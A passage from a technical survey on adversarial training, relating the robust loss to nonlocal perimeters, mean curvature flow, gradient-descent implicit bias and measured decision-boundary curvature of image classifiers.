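The same reasoning applies to regions of any shape. An operation called an opening relabels as 0 every part of A that no ball of radius ε can fit inside, such as a spike, a thin filament or a small island. Bungert and colleagues prove that an opening never raises the adversarial risk. The adversary could already defeat every label-1 example in the removed parts, and removing those parts can only put label-0 examples further from the boundary. The opposite operation, a closing, fills notches in A too narrow for a ball of radius ε, and it never raises the risk either.

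For Euclidean budgets, Bungert and colleagues also show that at least one optimal classifier has a boundary with no corners, whose direction changes continuously, even if the most accurate ordinary classifier has a jagged boundary. This is the closest the theory comes to proving that worst-case augmentation smooths the boundary.

The theorem guarantees that a smooth optimum exists, but not that every optimum is smooth. Any region between the opening and the closing of an optimal region is also optimal, however ragged its edge. An optimiser that reached the lowest possible adversarial risk could therefore still end up with a ragged boundary, at least where the opening and the closing differ. A full ball of radius ε also cannot always touch the boundary from both sides. In one of the paper's examples, the largest radius that works for both sides at once is 0.41ε.

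### The limit of small budgets

As ε shrinks, the strips thin and the nonlocal perimeter approaches an ordinary one. For continuous densities, the limit is the integral of ρ₀ + ρ₁ along the boundary, which is the boundary's length weighted by the local density of data from both classes. This limit is easy to calculate for a fixed smooth boundary. Bungert and Stinson prove the harder result that the perimeters Gamma-converge, a form of convergence designed so that the minimisers of a sequence of problems approach a minimiser of the limit problem. They allow densities with jumps, provided the total density never falls to zero inside the domain.

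The result implies that when the adversary is very weak, the ordinary risk dominates, so the optimal classifier must be close to a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible ordinary risk. If there are several Bayes classifiers, then under a smoothness condition, any sequence of optimal robust classifiers with shrinking budgets has a subsequence that converges to the one with the smallest weighted perimeter. For example, in a one-dimensional dataset where points between −1 and 1 are labeled by coin flips, every threshold in that interval is equally accurate, and the optimal classifier under a weak adversary puts its threshold where the data are sparsest.

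If there is only one Bayes classifier, the penalty does not affect the limit, and the robust boundary converges to the Bayes boundary, however long and complicated it is.

Several researchers have compared adversarial training to mean curvature flow, in which each point of a boundary moves at a speed equal to its curvature. The flow irons out sharp bends quickly and gentle ones slowly, and it shortens the boundary as fast as possible. A circle of radius 1 shrinks to radius √(1 − 2t) after time t and disappears at t = ½. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, make the comparison rigorous for a modified training scheme:

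1. Start from a Bayes classifier.
2. Relabel all the data with the current classifier.
3. Weight each example by its distance to the current boundary, divided by ε.
4. Find the region that minimises the weighted error plus the nonlocal perimeter, and return to step 2.

As ε shrinks and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε, the boundary follows a weighted mean curvature flow, for as long as that flow stays smooth. Its speed towards the inside of the region is

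V = H − ∇log ρ · ν

where H is the mean curvature (the sum of the principal curvatures), ρ is the total data density and ν is the inward normal. The H term shortens the boundary, and the density term moves it towards sparser data.

Ordinary adversarial training has neither the relabelling nor the distance weights. Without the weights, a smooth boundary would not move at all once ε was small enough, because even a slight shift would increase the error by more than it reduced the perimeter penalty. The theorem is therefore only suggestive about adversarial training in practice, where training solves one problem with one budget and the original labels keep pulling the boundary back towards the data.

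### How far the robust boundary moves

A natural worry is that a shorter boundary is a less accurate one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound the distance between the robust boundary and the Bayes boundary. They assume that the Bayes classifier is unique, and that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from its boundary. Within any bounded part of the space, and for a Euclidean adversary:

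- If the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp cusps, the distance is at most a constant times √ε.
- If its direction also changes at a bounded rate, the distance is at most a constant times ε.

Two calculations explain the exponents. Suppose the Bayes region is a quadrant and the classifier rounds off its corner at scale r. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the adversarial risk by about εr. It also mislabels an area of order r², but the class densities differ only by order r this close to the boundary, so the extra error is of order r³. The gain and the loss balance at r ~ √ε. Now suppose the Bayes region is a disc of radius 1 and the classifier shrinks its radius by r. The boundary shortens by 2πr, which lowers the risk by 2πεr, and the extra error is about πr², so the best choice is r = ε.

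In Morris and colleagues' simplified model for these examples, with ε = 0.01, the tip of the corner retreats by about 0.11 and the edge of the disc by 0.01, so most of the smoothing happens at corners.

Morris and Murray's earlier bound was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, halving that bound requires dividing the budget ε by 2³⁰⁷⁴, whereas halving √ε requires dividing it by only 4. The new result still depends on dimension, because its constant in the smooth case is proportional to d.

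The bounds support the idea that a flexible enough classifier can be robust without losing much accuracy. Earlier examples of a severe trade-off involved linear classifiers, whose boundaries cannot curve to fit the data. The bounds also imply that smoothing preserves any feature of the Bayes boundary much larger than √ε, however complicated that feature makes the boundary.

Morris and colleagues extend both rates to finite samples, but in the smooth case the number of examples required grows slightly faster than ε^(−2d). With ε = 0.1, that is about ten thousand examples in two dimensions and 10⁶¹⁴⁴ in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The finite-sample theorem therefore does not apply directly to images unless their effective dimension is far lower than the number of pixels.

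### The cost of learning the boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, ask how well any learning method can do with n examples. They replace the nonlocal perimeter with a closely related quantity, the boundary susceptibility B_r. This is the probability that an input has a point with a different predicted label within the attack radius r, which plays the role of ε. Unlike the perimeter, it includes examples the classifier gets wrong, so it depends only on the inputs and the decision regions. The adversarial risk is no longer an exact sum, but it stays within a factor of two:

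½(E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r

Here E₀ is the classifier's ordinary risk minus the lowest possible ordinary risk, and E_r is its adversarial risk minus that same minimum.

Their lower bound uses a version of the choice between keeping and deleting a pocket. Suppose the likelier label flips for a stretch of width h along one axis. If the chance of label 1 varies with smoothness β (at most 1), it can depart from ½ by only about h^β within the stretch. Ignoring the stretch adds about h · h^β to the ordinary risk. Keeping it creates a boundary and makes about a fraction r of the inputs susceptible, where r is the attack radius. The classifier must incur at least the smaller of these two risks, and ignoring the stretch adds less risk when h is below about r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the cut-off is of order 0.1, ten times the attack radius, which is the same square-root scale at which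 the robust boundary rounds off corners.

The full result is a minimax rate, the best guarantee that any method can give over all distributions in a class. Let α measure how rare ambiguous inputs are, so that the share of inputs whose chance of label 1 lies within t of ½ is at most a multiple of t^α. If the smoothness is the same in every direction and αβ < 1, the lowest achievable excess risk is of order

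n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The n term comes from learning from a finite sample. The r term comes from the adversary and remains even if the distribution is known exactly. When αβ > 1, the r term is proportional to r. If the smoothness differs between directions, the n term depends on an average of the smoothness values, whereas the r term depends only on the roughest direction.

To reach this rate, a method has to smooth more than it would without an adversary, which can reduce accuracy. In one dimension with β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8). A method that also achieves the best possible rate of ordinary accuracy can reach only n^(−1/3). Their ratio, n^(1/24), grows without limit but very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 1.8 at a million examples.

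Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that sets its amount of smoothing by its adversarial error on held-out data. They tested it on 569 breast cancer cases with three features each. Its test error, averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, against 6.8% for a neural network trained with PGD and 7.0% for one trained with TRADES. This result, in three dimensions, modestly supports the idea that smoothing the boundary is enough to gain robustness. In 3,072 dimensions, with β = 1 and α = ½, the n term for 50,000 examples is 0.995, so the theory guarantees almost nothing.

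### Random changes instead of an adversary

The identity so far concerns an adversary who searches the whole ball. MaxUp only picks the worst of a few random copies, so a different perimeter describes it better. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) analyses probabilistically robust learning, an earlier method that trains a classifier to withstand most random changes rather than all possible ones. In the method's original form, the loss on an example is 1 if the classifier mislabels more than a share p of the example's random copies, and 0 otherwise.

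That rule is flawed because a classifier can reach a loss of zero while misclassifying its own training data. Suppose the classifier gets an example wrong only because the example sits in a very thin spike of the wrong class. Almost all of its random copies land outside the spike and receive the correct label, so the example adds nothing to the loss.

The repaired version adds a penalty to the ordinary risk for correctly classified examples only. If a share t of an example's random copies end up on the wrong side, the penalty is Ψ(t), where Ψ increases from 0. The total penalty is a probabilistic perimeter. If Ψ is also concave, this perimeter satisfies the same inequality for unions and overlaps as the adversarial version, and an optimal classifier exists. With Ψ(t) = min(t/p, 1), the lowest achievable risk approaches that of adversarial training as p falls to zero, and that of ordinary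 training as p grows. The unrepaired version does not reduce to ordinary training for any p.

MaxUp fits this framework with a small change. If a share t of the random copies are on the wrong side, the chance that at least one of m draws is wrong is

Ψ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)^m

This function is concave and increasing, so under the 0-1 loss, training on the worst of the original and m random copies minimises exactly the ordinary risk plus a probabilistic perimeter. MaxUp, as Gong and colleagues define it, leaves out the original, so a misclassified example can have a loss below 1. This is a milder form of the flaw in the original rule. Ordinary noise augmentation, which uses a single copy and no original, minimises the ordinary risk on blurred data and has no perimeter term.

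The formula also gives the width of the strip around the boundary where the penalty is significant. The table shows the average penalty on a correctly classified example at various distances from a flat boundary, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The last column is for an adversary in 3,072 dimensions whose budget equals the typical length of the noise, about 55σ.

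| Distance to the boundary | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 16 | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.159 | 0.499 | 0.937 | 1 |
| 2σ | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.308 | 1 |
| 3σ | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 50σ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up the penalty over all distances gives an effective strip width of about 1.05σ for four copies, almost the same as the factor of 1.03σ in the first-order gradient penalty. The adversary's strip is more than fifty times as wide. MaxUp with Gaussian noise therefore penalises the boundary's length, but only through examples that lie very close to it.

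### Networks, losses and gaps in the data

The identity holds for every two-class classifier, including a neural network, because the count of errors does not depend on how the classifier computes its labels. The results about optimal classifiers also assume that training can choose any region. A real network can produce only the boundaries that its architecture allows, and training finds only some of those. With more than two classes, one can still split the errors into the same three groups, but the theorems on smoothness and rates cover only two classes. Where three classes meet, the boundary has a junction that the two-class geometry does not describe.

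The choice of loss is a more serious gap. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train on it, and practitioners use cross-entropy instead. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray give the corresponding penalty for cross-entropy, the average rise in the loss from an example to the worst point in its ball, and describe it as harder to interpret. The penalty also brings back the scaling problem, because larger weights can lower it without moving the boundary.

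Even with the 0-1 loss, the penalty can vanish on a finite dataset. Take one label-0 example at −1 and one label-1 example at 1. If ε is at most 1, a boundary at 0 classifies both examples correctly under every allowed perturbation, and the perimeter is zero. If ε is between 1 and 2, the ε-balls around the examples overlap. Any point in the overlap can have only one label, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least ½. The penalty forces a trade-off only when examples of different classes lie less than 2ε apart.

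Images probably lie much further apart than that. At the usual budget of 8 brightness levels, two photographs with different labels would have to agree to within 16 levels at every pixel and colour channel to be that close. Apart from mislabelled near-duplicates, few pairs are that similar. A sufficiently flexible classifier could then reach zero adversarial risk on the training set by labelling each image's ball correctly, and could draw the boundary anywhere between the balls.

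Targeted poisoning takes place in that space, since the attacker's chosen image is not in the training set. If the entire pocket of the wrong class around that image lies more than ε from every training image, the pocket adds nothing to the nonlocal perimeter on the training data, so removing it would not lower the training loss. If worst-case augmentation does remove the pocket, the cause must be something the theorem leaves out, such as the network's limited flexibility or a tendency of gradient descent to reach certain boundaries among those that fit the training data equally well.

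## Which boundary gradient descent chooses

When many boundaries fit the training data equally well, the optimiser determines which one the model learns. Soudry and colleagues showed that in ordinary training of a linear classifier, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, or distance to the closest examples. A similar theorem holds for adversarial training of linear classifiers, but the resulting boundary depends on the adversary's norm and budget.

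### From a subtraction to a direction

Take a linear classifier with score w·x, labels y = ±1 and a boundary through the origin. The signed score y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. An adversary with budget ε can lower it by exactly ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, so the worst-case logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖\*))

For general losses the dual norm came from a first-order approximation, but here the formula is exact at any budget.

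Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out which boundary gradient descent on such a loss reaches. They used the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large. If ε exceeds the largest margin that any flat boundary can achieve in the adversary's norm, the loss has a finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary training loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖\*, for some λ that depends on ε.

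With a smaller budget, the loss can approach zero, but only if the weights grow without limit. What matters then is the direction in which they grow:

1. Each gradient step adds to w a weighted sum of the altered examples (each multiplied by its label).
2. Once the scores are large, an example's weight in that sum is close to exp(−s), where s is its score after the worst change. An example with a worst-case score 10 higher than another's therefore pulls about 22,000 times less.
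3. After many steps, w consists almost entirely of contributions from the altered examples with the lowest worst-case scores.
4. A vector built this way meets the optimality conditions for the shortest w that keeps every worst-case score at 1 or more. That problem is convex, so the conditions identify its solution.

The solution is the robust maximum-margin classifier. Among weight vectors of length 1, it has the largest value of the smallest worst-case score.

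If the budget is Euclidean, the dual norm of every unit vector is 1. The adversary therefore reduces every candidate's margin by the same ε, and the best direction is still the one that ordinary training approaches. But adversarial training can approach it in far fewer steps. Li and colleagues set ε just below the maximum margin, by an amount that depends on the planned number of steps. The weight vector then has to grow very long to lower the loss, while its component in the wrong directions stays bounded. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a directional error of 0.01 takes about 10⁴ steps, compared with 10⁴³ for ordinary training. Choosing ε this way requires knowing the maximum margin in advance, but the result shows that adversarial training can speed up convergence without changing the final boundary.

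### Two points

Under a maximum-norm budget, the direction itself can change. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses a dataset of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled 1, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4. The boundary must pass through the origin, so the classifier in effect separates the two points from their mirror images.

Ordinary training tends towards the direction of the point nearest the origin on the segment joining the two examples. Here that point is the example (1/2, 1/4), so the direction is (2, 1)/√5. In adversarial training with positive weights, the worst change subtracts 1/4 from both coordinates of each example, which moves them to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The first example's worst-case score is therefore w₁/4. Among unit vectors, this score is largest at (1, 0), about 27 degrees from the ordinary solution.

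| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting direction of w | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, 0) |
| Smallest worst-case score | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| Smallest boundary distance, maximum norm | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| Smallest boundary distance, Euclidean | 0.559 | 0.500 |

Both classifiers withstand the full budget of 0.25, so they have the same robust accuracy on these points. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the points in the adversary's norm and closer to them in the Euclidean norm. Both boundaries are straight lines, so neither is smoother.

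The limit changes gradually with ε. At ε = 1/8 it is (3, 1)/√10, about 18 degrees from (1, 0), and from ε = 1/4 up to 1/2 it stays at (1, 0). Feng and Paudice give the general rule for a dataset with a single example: each coordinate gets weight in proportion to how much its size exceeds ε, and coordinates smaller than ε get none, so the classifier ignores any feature the adversary could erase.

Li and colleagues had proved convergence to the robust maximum-margin direction only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. Ignoring constants, this step size is about 10⁻²⁴ for a CIFAR-10 image. Feng and Paudice prove convergence for any constant step size, with an error of order log log t / log t after t steps. The two-point example attains this rate, so no faster rate holds in general. Its first weight grows like 4 log t and its second like 4 log log t, so, again ignoring constants,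 the direction is still about 11 degrees from its limit after a million steps and 8 degrees after a billion. Even in two dimensions, a real training run would stop well before the direction reached its limit.

### A loss that keeps rising

In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps can make the loss rise and fall at first, but after some point it only falls. Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which adversarial training never reaches such a point. The dataset is a single example with one strong coordinate and a huge number of weak ones, each smaller than ε. The best weight on a weak coordinate is zero, but the ℓ₁ norm has a kink there, so gradient steps keep moving the weight from one side of zero to the other. Each crossing adds little to the loss, but together they outweigh the progress on the strong coordinate and raise the loss infinitely often.

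The loss still tends to zero on any fixed dataset. But for any sufficiently large number of steps T, there is a dataset of this kind on which the loss after T steps remains above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. This rules out a uniform guarantee, though the example is extreme. With ε = 1, the constant in the proof is only 0.005, and the smallest dataset the proof covers has 286 million dimensions.

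### Sharpness in the weights

In optimisation research, "sharpness" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the step size, each gradient step lowers the loss. In ordinary full-batch training of neural networks, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

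Feng and Paudice measured sharpness during adversarial training of four kinds of network, from a fully connected one to a vision transformer. It rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended far below 2/η. The pattern also appeared with PGD in place of FGSM and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Small random changes to the training images did not produce it, which suggests that how the adversary chooses the changes matters, not only that the inputs keep changing. The experiments were small, mostly on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in four classes, with ℓ∞ budgets at most half the usual 8/255.

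Sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not the input, so low sharpness is not evidence of a smoother decision boundary. In the earlier cat example, multiplying the weights by ten lowers the sharpness at the cat one unit inside the boundary by a factor of about 4,300 without moving the boundary.

The toy model in which Feng and Paudice prove their sharpness result has the opposite mismatch. Its predictor has two weights, a and b, and outputs b(a + z) for input z. The only training example has input and target both zero. If b = 0, the output is zero for every input, so the function is flat, but the sharpness is (|a| + ε)², which can be arbitrarily large. From a suitable starting point and for small η, adversarial training leads to a small a and a sharpness of order η + ε², while ordinary training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. No comparable proof exists for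 the networks in their experiments.

### How many random copies guarantee a margin

The theorems on adversarial training assume an exact search for the worst change. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, instead study training on randomly changed copies of the examples. They consider every linear classifier that separates the augmented data and find the smallest Euclidean distance from any of these classifiers' boundaries to the original examples. Any training method that fits all the copies with a linear classifier is guaranteed a boundary at least that far from the original examples.

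Adding fewer than d + 1 points in d dimensions cannot guarantee a positive margin, because some separating boundary touches an original example. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, a guarantee requires at least 3,073 added points. In principle, d + 1 points can be enough to force the maximum margin, but placing them correctly requires already knowing the maximum-margin boundary.

Random noise needs far more. If N copies each differ from their original by noise of length r, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guaranteed margin is no more than

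r · √(2 log(N/δ) / d)

With 99% probability, four noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would guarantee at most about a tenth of r. Guaranteeing half of r would take more than 10¹⁶⁴ copies. This happens for the same reason that MaxUp's gradient penalty is weak.

Longer noise helps up to a point. Rajput and colleagues show that if r is somewhat less than √d times the maximum margin γ, about d² copies of each example are enough to guarantee a constant fraction of γ, just under a quarter with the constants in their theorem. For a CIFAR-10 image, d² is 9.4 million copies. Fresh noise in every epoch adds to the count, but 200 epochs with four copies each give only 800 per image. If r is above roughly 15√d · γ, the noise can leave no flat boundary that separates the classes. They prove that this almost certainly happens with 16d copies of an example when the dataset has one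 example in each class.

One adversarially chosen copy per example is enough to certify a given linear classifier, because a classifier that is right on the worst point within ε of the example is right on every point within ε. The worst point depends on the weights, so training has to find a new one at every step. Rajput and colleagues left the analysis of adversarial training as an open problem.

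Their counts are pessimistic about sampling in one respect, because they assume the worst separating boundary, which gradient descent does not choose even without augmentation. The counts limit the margin that random copies can guarantee, and a classifier trained on a few copies may well have a larger one. But much of that margin would then be due to the optimiser or the architecture.

Some of this also applies to curved boundaries. Rajput and colleagues study classifiers that assign one label to everything inside the convex hull of any tight cluster of same-class examples. For some datasets of n examples in d dimensions, guaranteeing these classifiers a positive margin using perturbations of bounded size requires about n(d + 1) added points, or 154 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Without this restriction, a classifier can fit every added point and still have a boundary that touches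 the original examples.

### What carries over to deep networks

The strongest theorems for deep networks concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training moves the weights towards a direction that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of a maximum-margin problem. These are the optimality conditions from step 4 above, and for a linear classifier they are enough to identify the maximum margin. The problem for a deep network is not convex, so a point can satisfy them without being the best solution.

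Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to adversarial training with FGSM or PGD. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the weights of a homogeneous network approach a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on adversarial examples. They also prove that deep linear networks, which stack several weight matrices with no activation between them, converge to the maximum-margin direction of the original data. Li and colleagues proved this for a single layer and a Euclidean budget.

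The margin in these theorems is the smallest signed score divided by a power of the weights' length. For a linear classifier, this equals the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest data point. This is not true for a deep network, because the score can change at very different rates around different inputs. A deep network can therefore have a large margin even if its boundary passes close to the data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the result as a bias towards margin maximisation "in parameter space".

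*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) describes a theorem by Frei and colleagues about two-layer ReLU networks trained on data that form nearly uncorrelated clusters. Ordinary training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) finds a network that is accurate on new data but vulnerable to small adversarial changes, even though a much more robust network of the same type exists. Gradient descent therefore can't be relied on in general to find a robust boundary without a worst-case objective.

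The margin that gradient-based training favours also depends on the optimiser. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) show this for a broad family of steepest-descent methods on homogeneous networks, where the method determines which margin starts to grow once training accuracy is perfect. Networks with skip connections, such as the ResNets in many robustness experiments, are generally not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the KKT result to some non-homogeneous networks, but for ordinary rather than adversarial training.

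Li and colleagues tried adversarial training on small nonlinear networks that separated handwritten 2s from 9s. It fitted the clean training images faster than ordinary training did, as their linear theory would suggest, and the advantage shrank as the networks got wider. They compared training loss and accuracy, which don't measure the shape of the boundary.

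## Measured boundaries of trained networks

Researchers can measure the shape of a decision boundary by probing a trained network near its test images. The studies below use five measures, and a boundary that looks smooth by one can look rough by another. None of them measured a network trained with MaxUp. Their evidence comes from related methods, mostly adversarial training but also random noise and ordinary augmentation.

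### Five measures of smoothness

| Measure | What it records | Effect of multiplying every class score by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | Distance from an image to the nearest point of the boundary | None |
| Principal curvature | How sharply the boundary bends, in each direction along it | None |
| Boundary thickness | Distance over which the network's preference for a class falls from strong to zero | Much thinner |
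| Rugosity | How much the slope of a class score changes between an image and nearby points | Ten times as large |
| Decision-function roughness | Share of random points, at a fixed distance from an image, that get a different label from the image | None |

Thickness and rugosity can therefore change without the boundary moving. In the earlier cat example, suppose thickness is the distance over which the gap between the two class probabilities falls from 0.75 to zero. For any cat at least two units inside the boundary, thickness is 1.95 when ‖w‖ = 1 and 0.195 when ‖w‖ = 10.

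The other three measures can also disagree. Suppose one point lies 0.1 from a straight boundary in the plane, and another lies at the centre of a circular region of radius 1. The line is smoother by curvature, since its curvature is 0 and the circle's is 1. But the circle is smoother by distance, since its point is ten times as far from the boundary. It is also smoother by roughness, since a random step of length 0.5 never crosses it but crosses the line 44% of the time.

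### Fifty directions from each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far the boundary lies from an image in many directions at once. They compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. One was trained on ordinary images and had 95% accuracy, and the other was trained adversarially with a budget of 0.5 and had 91%. They measured the distances from 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly.

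For each image x, an optimiser looks for a short change δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖

The first term rewards a high loss on the correct class, and the second keeps the change short. The altered image must have valid pixel values, and the network must misclassify it. Once the optimiser finds such a change, it starts again, requiring the next change to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. The first direction points to the nearest boundary the optimiser can find, and later ones usually reach the boundary at a greater distance. The search stopped at 50 directions per image. The distances are upper bounds, because a better optimiser might find a shorter change.

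Paiton and colleagues list each network's accuracy at several lengths of change. Dividing by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of the 100 images that keep their correct label:

| Euclidean length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
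| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images. The median distance in the first direction is a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. These distances are small. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about half a brightness level out of 255.

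The number of close directions is also evidence of the boundary's shape. If a boundary is flat and the first direction points straight at it, every direction perpendicular to the first runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so if the search is exact, nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. The search found 50 for every image in both networks, which suggests that both networks' boundaries bend around the images.

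To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them and located the boundary along each by binary search. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added directions, and more slowly than the number of directions. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or on thin spikes of the wrong class. An ordinary network's boundary seems to be close to the image across a broad region, so removing a few pockets would not make the network robust. The evidence is incomplete because the figures leave out boundary points outside the valid pixel range, which left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. These networks were trained on clean data, so the results don't cover the pockets that a poisoning attack creates.

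### How sharply the boundary bends

Near any point on the boundary between two classes, one can write the boundary as a graph, with one input coordinate as a function g of all the others. In two dimensions, its curvature is the textbook expression

g″ / (1 + g′²)^(3/2)

which is one over the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at that point. In higher dimensions a matrix called the shape operator takes the place of this number. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 of them. To find the curvature within a smaller set of directions, Paiton and colleagues project the shape operator onto those directions.

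The calculation needs second derivatives, so they used networks with smooth ELU activations instead of ReLUs. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the formula would give zero on every piece. They tested the method on spheres, where every principal curvature is one over the radius, and the results were correct to within rounding error. Two earlier formulas gave wrong values on this test, though the errors in one of them, by Poole and colleagues, are exactly what a single extra curvature of zero would produce.

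They then measured curvature at boundary points around 50 test images, using ten of the directions found for each. Both networks' boundaries bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The adversarially trained network's boundary was flatter, both near adversarial examples and at points between two ordinary test images. The difference was large in the directions the adversarial search had found and much smaller in random ones. This matters for MaxUp with noise, which samples only random directions. Even if it flattened the boundary in the directions an attacker would search, a test along random directions could easily miss the effect.

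Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. The two ordinarily trained networks had almost the same boundary distances, while the larger adversarially trained network had a somewhat more distant boundary than the smaller one. These differences were small compared with the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. The training method affected distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy did, but the curvature evidence for the larger network is limited to ten images and eight directions. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, and justified this by the small variation between five training runs on MNIST.

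Adversarial training made the boundary flatter but often more complex in one respect, because it increased the variety of wrong classes near an image. This happened for eight of the ten classes with the ResNet-50 networks and for six with the larger networks.

The comparison with mean curvature flow would suggest this kind of flattening, but the experiment cannot show that flatness causes robustness, because adversarial training changed the distance, the curvature and the accuracy together. The greater distance alone would make a network harder to attack.

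### Curvature estimates from labels alone

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature for many more networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers with standardised attack results. The method needs only the label a network gives to each input. It starts from a source image and a point on the boundary with another class, then works in a two-dimensional slice that contains both:

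1. Search along a semicircle in the slice to find another boundary point.
2. Consider all the circles that pass through both boundary points.
3. On each circle, mark the point closest to the source image. Together these marks form a curve.
4. Search along that curve for the place where the label changes. This picks out one circle, and its radius gives the curvature.

The radius is in units of the current distance from the source image, so estimates are comparable only at similar distances. The table lists curvatures, converted back from Sun's logarithms, for WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at distances between 1 and 2.

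| Norm used in robust training | Robust accuracy in that norm | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0% | 0.53 |
| ℓ₂ | 66.4% | 0.17 |
| ℓ₂ | 78.8% | 0.036 |
| ℓ₂ | 83.7% | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞ | 54.9% | 0.15 |
| ℓ∞ | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ | 59.6% | 0.18 |
| ℓ∞ | 67.7% | 0.048 |

Every robust network's boundary was about 3 to 15 times flatter than the ordinary network's. This held for both norms, even though the estimates use Euclidean distance. On ImageNet, the boundaries of three ℓ∞-robust networks were 11 to 22 times flatter than an ordinary network's at the closest distances. Sun concludes that curvature tracks the degree of robustness, but the two are only loosely related among the robust networks. The most robust ℓ₂ network had a more curved boundary than the second most robust at every distance measured.

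Two further groups of networks were trained in ways closer to ordinary augmentation. Sun tested three ImageNet networks built to withstand common corruptions such as blur, which were trained on random alterations rather than adversarial ones. Their boundaries were only 1.4 to 1.7 times flatter than the ordinary network's. The other group came from work on randomised smoothing, which trains a network on images with Gaussian noise and then classifies by a vote over noisy copies. On ImageNet, their boundaries were 10 to 21 times flatter, about as much as those of the adversarially trained networks. Heavy noise may therefore flatten a boundary without an adversary, as Bishop's penalty would suggest, though the vote would also smooth the boundary.

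The estimates are rough because each one describes a single slice, which Sun picks from a small number of label queries, with a typical error of about 40 degrees in its direction. Raising the initial number of queries from 10 to 40 lowered the average estimate by about a quarter, which is too little to explain a factor of 3 or more. A bigger concern is that the networks differ in many ways besides curvature, including their training data and how long they were trained.

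Sun also found that the flatter of two boundaries can be easier to attack. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the boundary with a specific wrong class had a curvature of 0.53, while the boundary with whichever wrong class the attack reached first had a curvature of 0.17. Attackers need a smaller change to reach the second boundary because any wrong class counts as a success. Low curvature therefore does not make a network hard to attack if the boundary is close.

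### Thick boundaries

The earlier studies measured the network's outputs around the boundary instead of the boundary's own geometry. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, took the straight segment from an image to an adversarial example and recorded how much of it the network spends in a chosen range of uncertainty:

thickness = average of (segment length) × (share of the segment where α < g < β)

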